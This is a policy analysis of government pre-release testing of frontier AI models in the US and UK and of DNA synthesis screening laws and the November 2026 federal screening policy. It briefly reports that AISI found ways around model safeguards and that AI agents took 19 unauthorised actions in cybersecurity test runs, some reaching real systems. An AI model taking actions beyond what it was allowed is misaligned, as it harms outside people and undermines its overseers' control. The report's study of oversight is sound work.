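In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

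OpenAI's own safety framework had not required this. The company judged that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short of the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to government control of access as a long-term default, saying this kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that agreeing was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported.

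CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The 13-day delay was worthwhile if those changes made the model safer, but an outsider would need to know what they were to judge.

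When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that the companies alone make decisions about releases.

### What the government testers can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to testing in 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none so that testers can measure the underlying model's capabilities. Staff from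 other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar arrangements. One is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which outlines a "shared intent" to collaborate. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July that AISI gets early access to the main new models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

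| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| What it tests | Abilities that affect national security, and safeguards | Dangerous abilities and safeguards, including those for biology |
| What it publishes | Some findings, but no list of all its evaluations | Some findings, but no running list of models under test |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

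According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biology safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, which led OpenAI to make repairs. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Companies gave the testers much more access than customers get, probably in part because they expected the testers to help them.

The public sees only some of the results. The British government refuses to give ongoing updates on which models AISI is testing, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI has disclosed problems in its own testing, however. It reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during 122 cybersecurity test runs in July. Some of these actions affected real people and systems outside the test, but AISI found no resulting harm.

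A test cannot keep a dangerous model off the market if the developer disagrees with the tester. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including weaknesses that might expose instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic says no tester found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts may be true if AISI's findings were narrow. Anthropic may have been right that its other safeguards were sufficient, but nobody else had a say in whether to release the models.

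*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal right to test models, and of a "power to stop", among the gaps in British law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected mandatory testing on 6 December. He argued that developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law could lose the country access to their models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. Britain does have less leverage than the United States, but this also means AISI's access lasts only as long as foreign companies find it useful.

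### Is cooperation voluntary?

CAISI cannot block a model, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which can use export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, signed the letter to Anthropic. A company that refuses to work with CAISI is therefore refusing an official who may be able to take its model off the market. Cooperating is also risky, because it gives his staff evidence that could justify a restriction.

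Companies remain legally free to refuse a test. Just Security argues that the administration could not have lawfully created a licensing requirement through the June order alone, because it would need statutory authority. Export control law provides some authority, but it governs foreigners' access to a product, not whether the product is safe for Americans. Using that law had the effect of a recall only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A company that verified every user's nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans.

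The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner wrote both this and the *Lawfare* analysis, so the two are not independent. But the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different political position.

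There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with export controls, and Altman described the talks in friendly terms. But two weeks earlier, the government had given OpenAI's main rival about 90 minutes to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, forcing the company to withdraw both, so OpenAI could see the risk of refusing without being threatened. The White House is right that no formal permission is required, but a sensible company would still act as though it were.

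Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gave companies another reason to be careful. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Because the state opposed the limits Anthropic wanted on a dual-use technology, the strength of the company's voluntary commitment depended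 on its bargaining position.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the export controls continued this feud and that officials were not seriously alarmed by the model. That may be true, but two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to hold back a model. At least some of the concern about hacking therefore seems to have been genuine.

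### The price of delay and secrecy

The controls came only weeks after Anthropic, last valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). Its customers lost access to a model they had been using for three days, and organisations abroad lost a tool for defending their computers.

Uncertainty probably harms companies more than delay does. A company can plan for a 30-day review, but not for an order to withdraw a product the same evening. It also needs to know what standard to meet. Anthropic pointed out that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if one such jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could safely release anything. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some people in the industry began to miss the Biden administration's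 approach to regulation.

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A two-week delay will not help a competitor much. The greater danger is that foreign customers will hesitate to rely on American models if Washington can cut off their access overnight.

Anthropic has proposed clarifying the standard with a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the technique that triggered the June controls would have scored low on the first criterion. Officials might disagree, but they would have to identify which rating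 they dispute.

The public has even less information than the companies. The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release information in November. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share those models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI, whose work depends on getting models before release. Biosecurity researchers also cannot find out whether the final version covers more than hacking.

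Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Without published criteria, nobody outside the process could tell a biased decision from an honest one. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases, in which a president gives one party's national committee early access to a model or delays one company's release while approving a competitor's. It does not allege that either has happened.

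The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass and attackers could learn from them. That does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the time limits or the appeals process, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from these.

### What should replace it

Few of these critics want the government to stop reviewing models. Anthropic repeated on the day it had to withdraw its own models that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

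Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that frontier developers be required to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

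Amodei's plan differs from the June order mainly in covering what happens inside a company before it has anything to release. A developer can use a model internally for months, and thieves or dishonest employees could misuse it in that time. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent this.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies want rules that will protect them from competitors. The charge deserves serious consideration because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a newcomer cannot. But the plan targets frontier developers, so its costs would fall first on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The present arrangement is at least as vulnerable to capture, since officials negotiate in private with a few large companies under rules nobody else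 can read. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by basing the duties on what a model can do and having the government pay for the tests.

Some biosecurity experts also want binding rules, which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would base on a model's biological capabilities. Such a law would need a biological test, which would be harder to build than the NSA's hacking test. Testers can often see within hours whether a model has broken into a computer, while the laboratory study of 153 novices took about two months. A 30-day review would have to rely on quicker, weaker evidence, so the law would need to specify how much doubt is enough to delay a release.

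## The 2026 open letter: companies ask for mandatory DNA screening

On 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed his order on frontier models, the heads of several leading AI companies asked Congress for a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Leaders of several DNA companies also signed the open letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

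### Who signed and who did not

Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress, organised the letter, according to *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Signatories from the DNA industry included the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, the chief technology officer of ATUM, and James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the IGSC. NSCEB (2026), the federal commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories in the week of publication. The list has since grown to more than 120.

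The letter's careful wording probably helped it attract so many signatories. It describes the evidence on present-day threats from AI as "genuinely mixed" and points out that scientists recognised the danger of unscreened DNA decades ago. People who think fears about AI are exaggerated could therefore sign it. The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

Some large companies are missing from the list. Hovde and colleagues name IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher as the four companies that control much of the bulk DNA market, but only Twist's leaders signed. One IDT scientist signed, and nobody from GenScript, Thermo Fisher or the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did. Nobody from the AI developers xAI and Amazon signed either.

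A company's absence from the letter is weak evidence that it opposes mandatory screening. IDT and Ginkgo had already endorsed the main Senate bill in February, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. GenScript helped found the IGSC, so it has at least promised to screen its own orders, but it is unclear whether it wants a law.

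### The case for keeping records

The signatories want Congress to make DNA providers and manufacturers of synthesis machines check requested sequences and verify customers before shipping. They also want providers to record orders and sequences. If a dangerous organism got past screening, investigators could then trace it to its source, even if no single order had looked suspicious. The letter adds that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it.

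Keeping order records is a sensible second line of defence, since no screening system will catch everything. But the records contain only the identity the customer gave, so they are only as reliable as the company's check on the customer. They would also do little to deter someone who did not mind getting caught. The letter does not specify how long companies should keep records or who may see them, which matters to customers with confidential designs. IGSC members already keep theirs for at least eight years, so the duty would mostly affect companies outside the consortium.

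### What the Senate bill would require

Congress has three bills on the subject. The most detailed is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January.

S. 3741 would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. The rules would apply to anyone who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, wherever the seller is based, and to companies that sell synthesis equipment there. The bill does not seem to cover companies that only resell DNA made by others, or American providers that sell only to customers abroad.

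Providers would have to verify their customers and screen orders against an official list of sequences of concern. They would also need to be able to submit privacy-protected information about suspicious orders to a shared system that could detect a dangerous order split among several companies. This would serve part of the purpose of the record keeping proposed in the letter, but only for orders that already look suspicious. The bill does not explicitly require providers to keep records of other orders. Regulators could probably add that requirement, because auditors need records to check orders.

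Companies told Hovde and colleagues that their biggest burden was uncertainty about what counts as "good enough" screening, and the official list would help with that. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that list-based screening may soon become obsolete as AI tools generate new sequences. S. 3741 partly addresses this with a fast procedure for adding sequences to the list. It also directs NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop guidelines for judging unfamiliar sequences and to research models that predict what a sequence does.

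The largest change from self-regulation is in who checks that providers follow the rules. Nobody tests a company again after it joins the IGSC. S. 3741 would create a conformity assessment system, a formal process for confirming that each provider complies, with audits and red-teaming at random intervals. In red-teaming, testers try to get a dangerous order past the provider. A provider that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The bill does not specify who would carry out the audits.

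The attorney general could sue a provider that broke the screening rules. A court could order the provider to stop and could impose damages of up to $750,000 on a company or $500,000 on an individual. The text is unclear on whether these limits apply to each violation or to all of them together. For a large provider, losing its approved status could be worse than the damages, because recipients of federal funds could buy only from providers that comply.

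Providers would pay for their own screening, and the bill authorises no new money for Commerce or NIST. Commerce would advise providers on ambiguous screening results. Providers could also use a faster review for established institutions and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products.

NIST would also set up a "biotechnology governance sandbox", a secure environment for testing biosecurity tools, where experts from outside government could also try different methods of oversight. The White House would have 90 days after the law's enactment to assess federal biosecurity oversight and draw up a plan for improving it. It would later have to consider adding any methods that had worked in the sandbox. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, call the deadline ambitious but welcome the review. They argue that the government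 has rarely evaluated its existing biosecurity policies, and that some would not have prevented the incidents that prompted them.

### The House bills, and where all three stand

On 20 July, the House passed a much narrower bill, H.R. 3029, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). It would direct NIST to research how to test screening tools, protect databases of dangerous sequences and assess whether a provider's system works. NIST would also convene a consortium of companies, universities, non-profits and customers to agree on good practice. Brian Babin, the Republican who managed the debate, assured members that the bill created no "new regulatory regime".

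The third bill, H.R. 10197, aims "to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Like S. 3741, it has support from both parties.

| | S. 3741 | H.R. 3029 | H.R. 10197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 29 January 2026 | 28 April 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
| Main purpose | Make screening compulsory | Develop tests and voluntary standards | Improve the security of DNA synthesis |
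| Money | None specified | $5 million a year for 2027–2031, from funds authorised for NIST | Not established |
| Latest stage | Senate Commerce Committee | Passed the House; now with the Senate Commerce Committee | House Energy and Commerce Committee |

None of the three bills has become law. The legislative tracker Modern Action lists referral to the Senate committee as the latest action on H.R. 3029. On 12 November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged Congress to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both chambers by then. Congress will therefore almost certainly not meet the letter's request for action "this session".

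H.R. 3029, the bill that has advanced furthest, would place no duty on any company. But it would pay for tests that a law like S. 3741 would need, so passing it first would be useful progress.

### Why companies would ask for this

The most obvious reason for DNA providers to support a mandate is cost. Some of their competitors in the United States and many abroad save money by not screening, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). A mandate would make those competitors pay for screening too, while adding little to the costs of a company that already screens well.

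A badly designed mandate could have the opposite effect. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that if a country regulates only its own providers, customers may turn to cheaper foreign ones. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that American companies and laboratories already send a growing amount of low-cost bulk work to China. As of January, only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the federal screening framework.

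S. 3741 is meant to prevent this by covering foreign companies that sell to American customers. A court order would be hard to enforce against a seller with no American office, but the seller would still lose federally funded customers. The White House's November policy will put similar pressure on suppliers. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that a supplier with only private customers will still have little reason to pay for screening.

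Companies also prefer one set of rules to many. Legislators in New York and California have introduced their own screening bills, and the letter asks for "a consistent national standard rather than a patchwork of conflicting laws". But it also encourages states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines. This is a reasonable fallback, and state laws might push Congress to act. S. 3741 would replace voluntary federal guidance, but it would not guarantee a single standard, because it has no clause overriding state law and states could still add their own requirements.

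The letter also mentions public trust, which one careless company could damage for the whole industry. Many of the people involved also seem genuinely worried. DNA companies began screening about 20 years ago, long before chatbots drew attention to the subject. Even then, their motives were mixed. Epstein and colleagues report that the industry acted partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned.

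Outsiders cannot separate these motives, so it is more useful to ask whether a company supports rules that would burden it. Signing the letter was a fairly small burden, since it does not mention audits or penalties. Endorsing S. 3741 showed more commitment because the bill includes both. Twist, IDT and Ginkgo endorsed it even though its surprise tests could embarrass them, much as the outside test in 2024 embarrassed IGSC members. Aclid also endorsed the bill, but it sells screening software and would gain customers from a mandate.

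### Are AI companies passing on the burden?

AI companies risked less by signing, because DNA providers would pay for most of what the letter proposes. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that the AI companies' technology helped create the threat, but neither the letter nor S. 3741 would impose any duties on them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy likewise places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers.

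Anthropic has a good answer to this objection. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, whose first and longer part proposes duties for companies like itself. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to:

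- test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons
- publish a safety framework, follow it and certify every year that they have done so
- publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months
- report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days
- give an independent evaluator access to their best models and unredacted risk reports, and let it publish its own assessment

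Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global revenue, so a large company could owe far more than California's $1 million limit. Anthropic also wants Congress to leave state AI laws in place unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

DNA screening appears in the second part, as one of 13 measures against biological threats. Others include monitoring for new pathogens, stockpiling respirators and developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. Anthropic supports regulating DNA providers as one of many defences, and would accept heavier duties itself.

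The proposals are less firm on the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter such releases, but it offers several designs and says governments could start with a less strict one. In one design, an agency could stop a developer from releasing more models until it had corrected a violation. The agency could act only on specified grounds, such as an inadequate outside evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and might have to go to court first. These limits would protect developers from sudden, unexplained orders like the one Anthropic received that June, but they could also slow the agency's response in an emergency.

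Like existing laws based on computing power, the thresholds would miss most biological design models. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, but for biology it would make sense now, because a small specialised model can be more useful for designing a virus than a large chatbot.

The objection is therefore unfair as a description of what Anthropic wants, but it may prove correct about what Congress does. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that mandatory DNA screening was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". That description does not fit a power to block AI models. Some companies whose leaders signed the letter have opposed strict AI laws, as Meta and OpenAI did in California in 2024. They could get the DNA law they asked for and avoid the AI law Anthropic proposed.

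Putting duties on DNA providers still makes sense, because screening applies whichever AI model helped to design an order. The difficulty is who should pay for the screening. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's framework asks AI companies to contribute. Contributing to free screening software or NIST's tests would cost them very little and make it much harder to accuse them of passing the burden on to DNA providers.

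### Could a mandate shut out small companies?

Large DNA providers face a different suspicion, that they want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Mehta and Hopkins consider this kind of regulatory capture a real risk, but Hovde and colleagues, who also support a mandate, find the concern largely unpersuasive.

Much depends on how many of the costs are fixed. A provider might need a compliance officer, an annual audit and software that meets the official standard, however few orders it receives. The following figures are invented, but they show how this affects companies of different sizes:

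| | Large provider | Small specialised provider |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per year | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per order if compliance costs $200,000 a year | $0.20 | $100 |
| Cost per order if compliance costs $40,000 a year | $0.04 | $20 |

If the small provider makes $100 on each order, the higher compliance cost would wipe out its margin but barely affect its large competitor. At the lower cost, the small provider could survive by accepting a smaller profit or raising its prices a little. The rules could therefore protect large companies even if nobody intended them to.

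Hovde and colleagues give several reasons to expect the lower cost. Free and commercial screening tools already exist. In the bulk market, newcomers struggle mainly because large factories make DNA more cheaply, and screening adds little to that disadvantage. Smaller companies tend to sell long or difficult sequences, and often work closely enough with each customer to know what the order is for. Hovde and colleagues would let these companies comply with light documentation of what they already do.

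They also argue that the four largest providers cannot shape the rules in their own favor because they compete too fiercely with one another. This is less convincing, because companies that compete for customers can still share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Better evidence is that the leaders of Ansa and Ribbon Bio, both much smaller than Twist, signed the letter, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected a mandate to ruin their companies. But the signatories cannot include companies that have yet to be founded, which high fixed costs would hurt most.

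Free software would not remove the cost of audits or of experts who review flagged orders. To reduce the cost of expert review, Hovde and colleagues suggest that the government securely share its list of institutions registered to work with select agents. Approved screening companies could then clear researchers who had already shown a legitimate need. This would save time, but it would help well-known laboratories more than new ones, and being registered for one pathogen does not justify ordering another.

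Mehta and Hopkins propose that NIST publish its standards openly and encourage more independent companies to offer screening. Small providers could then buy a service that meets a public standard instead of building their own system, and competition should keep the price down. Open standards would also make it harder for a large provider to persuade regulators to base the rules on its own software.

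Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure screening tools, a mandate could become a compliance exercise with little security value. Requiring providers to use outside screeners before enough of them exist could also restrict the market. S. 3741 would give Commerce one year to write its rules, while H.R. 3029 would give NIST up to 18 months after the consortium's first meeting to report on the consortium's findings. If Congress passed both bills as written, small companies might have to choose and pay for a screening system before the consortium had agreed on what makes a system good. Congress could avoid this by starting with customer checks, which do not depend on new technical tests, and delaying penalties for poor sequence screening until NIST has published a test that any provider can run.

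## The US policy of November 2026: certified DNA suppliers

The White House can set conditions on federally funded research without Congress. It has used this power twice to require the laboratories it funds to buy from DNA suppliers that screen orders. The 2024 policy let suppliers attest to their own screening, while the policy published on 5 November 2026 makes federal agencies responsible for checking them.

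### The framework of 2024

The first attempt began with President Biden's executive order on AI, which directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to act on synthetic DNA. OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. Anyone who accepted federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers that followed the framework.

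According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies*, a supplier qualified by declaring that it complied, on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency. It also had to screen every order, verify anyone who ordered a sequence of concern or a benchtop machine, report orders that might not be legitimate, and keep records.

The declaration could be very short. In its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, the supplier Molecular Assemblies states that it complies and promises to update the statement if anything changes. Customers could not tell from this how well the company screened. Suppliers could also choose their own screening software, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained in its advice to them. They had to apply standards from NIST, the federal standards agency, only where these existed.

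*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the framework's two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to compare stretches of 200 letters or more with lists of controlled agents. From 13 October 2026, they were to check stretches of 50 letters, look for dangerous sequences not on the lists, and try to detect short pieces that someone could join into a longer sequence of concern.

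The second stage never took effect. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. OSTP missed the 3 August deadline. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* said that nobody could tell which standards applied. More than 400 days after the order, Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking OSTP whether a new framework existed. Companies that prepared early for the 2024 rules had spent money that slower competitors did not.

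### What the new policy requires

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came 15 months late. Like the old framework, it applies to organisations that receive federal life sciences funding, including those that get it through another organisation's grant. They will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesizers, only from "Adherent Suppliers".

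The Nuclear Threat Initiative and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, set out the main conditions. A supplier must:

- send every order of 50 letters or more to a screener that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep its screening records and its exchanges with customers for at least eight years

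Providers, equipment manufacturers and other vendors can meet the conditions individually or jointly. A reseller could therefore presumably rely on the manufacturer to do the screening, as long as someone in the supply chain meets each condition.

NIST has the largest role in certification. It will write the standards, check whether screeners meet them, and maintain both the official list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will work with the Department of Agriculture to publish the list of Adherent Suppliers.

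This should remove much of the uncertainty about what counts as adequate screening. It also separates screening from supplying DNA. An outside screener has less reason than a supplier to keep reviews short, although it may not want to annoy the suppliers who pay it. NIST will have to use its tests to catch any screener that becomes too lenient.

Buyers face the heaviest penalties. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A university that claimed to comply while its staff bought from unlisted suppliers could therefore face a fraud case. The Act lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf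 and keep part of the proceeds, so an employee could bring such a case.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Full implementation is therefore due in October 2027, when the policy will also replace the relevant parts of HHS's 2023 guidance. The government is then supposed to review it at least every four years. The 50-letter threshold will take effect about a year later than the 2024 framework planned, but with much better checks.

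### One order under the old and new rules

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a 900-letter gene for a vaccine project, and part of the gene resembles one from a controlled virus.

Under the first stage of the 2024 framework, the laboratory looked for a supplier that had declared its compliance. The supplier ran software of its own choosing, found the resemblance and asked the laboratory about its work. If the answers were satisfactory, it shipped the gene and filed the record. The supplier did not have to report the match to anyone outside the company, and no one checked whether it had asked any questions.

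Once the new policy takes full effect, the university's purchasing office will look for the supplier on the federal list. The supplier will verify the laboratory and send the sequence to its screener, which will use NIST's standards to find the match. The screener will report the flagged order directly to an authority such as the FBI. The supplier will still have to determine whether the order is legitimate and file its own report if it cannot.

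The laboratory will notice little difference in most purchases, but its university will have to make sure that nobody uses a grant to buy from an unlisted supplier. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) describes a shift in American policy from controlling organisms to controlling sequences. A compliance office that used to ask which pathogens were in the freezers will now also need to know what its scientists order. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects this to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

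The supplier will lose some of its discretion. Under the 2024 framework, it reported only orders that might be illegitimate, so it could clear an honest customer without telling anyone. Under the new policy, the authorities will hear about flagged orders even if the supplier has no concerns. Since flagged orders are almost always legitimate, most of these reports will be about honest scientists, and someone who works on dangerous viruses could appear in them many times.

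The reports are still worth having, because an authority that receives them from every screener could notice when one buyer has placed related orders with several suppliers, which no single supplier can see. But the FBI will need enough staff to sort through the reports. NIST, which is to standardise the timelines and procedures for reporting, should also seek a limit on how long the government keeps the names of people whose orders prove harmless.

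### Benchtop machines

The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop synthesizers, but a manufacturer that had approved a buyer could not control what the buyer made afterwards. Under the new policy, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Limited offline use will be possible under conditions that NIST has verified.

Checking each job is much better than checking only the buyer, because a machine may outlast the project, the staff and the company that bought it. But a laboratory that bought a machine to keep its designs private may now have to share them with a screener. Encrypted screening, which SecureDNA already offers for ordinary orders, could solve much of this problem.

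The rule applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones are already in use and could still be misused. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. The gap will shrink as laboratories replace their equipment, and the government could speed this up by paying for some trade-ins.

The day after the White House published the policy, Monrad and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could tell, no one worked full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Manufacturers and NIST therefore have less outside work to draw on for synthesizers than for ordinary DNA orders.

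### The main criticisms

Several biosecurity experts have welcomed the policy while pointing out its limits. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Esvelt said the policy would make it harder to misuse DNA, but objected to its scope and the length of the sequences it covers.

The policy does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories that spend their own money. Trump's 2025 order aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. The 2026 policy says only that agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that nothing in the policy enforces this.

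The best defence is that the White House can attach conditions to its own grants but generally needs Congress to regulate private purchases. Two of the bills before Congress would regulate them. Esvelt hopes suppliers will choose to screen everyone anyway. Large suppliers that already do so will probably continue, since a separate process for private customers would save them little and could damage their reputation. Suppliers with only private customers don't have these reasons to screen.

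**The length threshold.** Esvelt worries that someone could order pieces of DNA shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them. Monrad and colleagues agree that this is a growing problem, because new techniques have made short pieces more useful for building long sequences. They want suppliers to screen ever shorter pieces.

But a lower threshold would be expensive. Laboratories routinely order pieces of about 20 letters to copy and test DNA. These are among the industry's cheapest products, so even a small screening cost could take most of the margin. It is also harder to tell what a customer is making from a very short piece, because harmless and dangerous organisms can share the same sequence. Looking for suspicious combinations of short orders would make more sense than having an expert review each one. The second stage of the 2024 framework would have required suppliers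 to have some way of detecting such combinations.

The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy warned that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. This is probably the most serious practical problem, because the rest of the system depends on NIST verifying screeners for suppliers to use. If the work runs late, the White House will have to postpone the rules or let laboratories buy from suppliers that nobody has properly checked. If NIST verifies only one or two screeners in time, those companies could charge suppliers high prices. EBRC (2025), the research consortium that ran the workshops with DNA providers, had already recommended funding NIST for this work.

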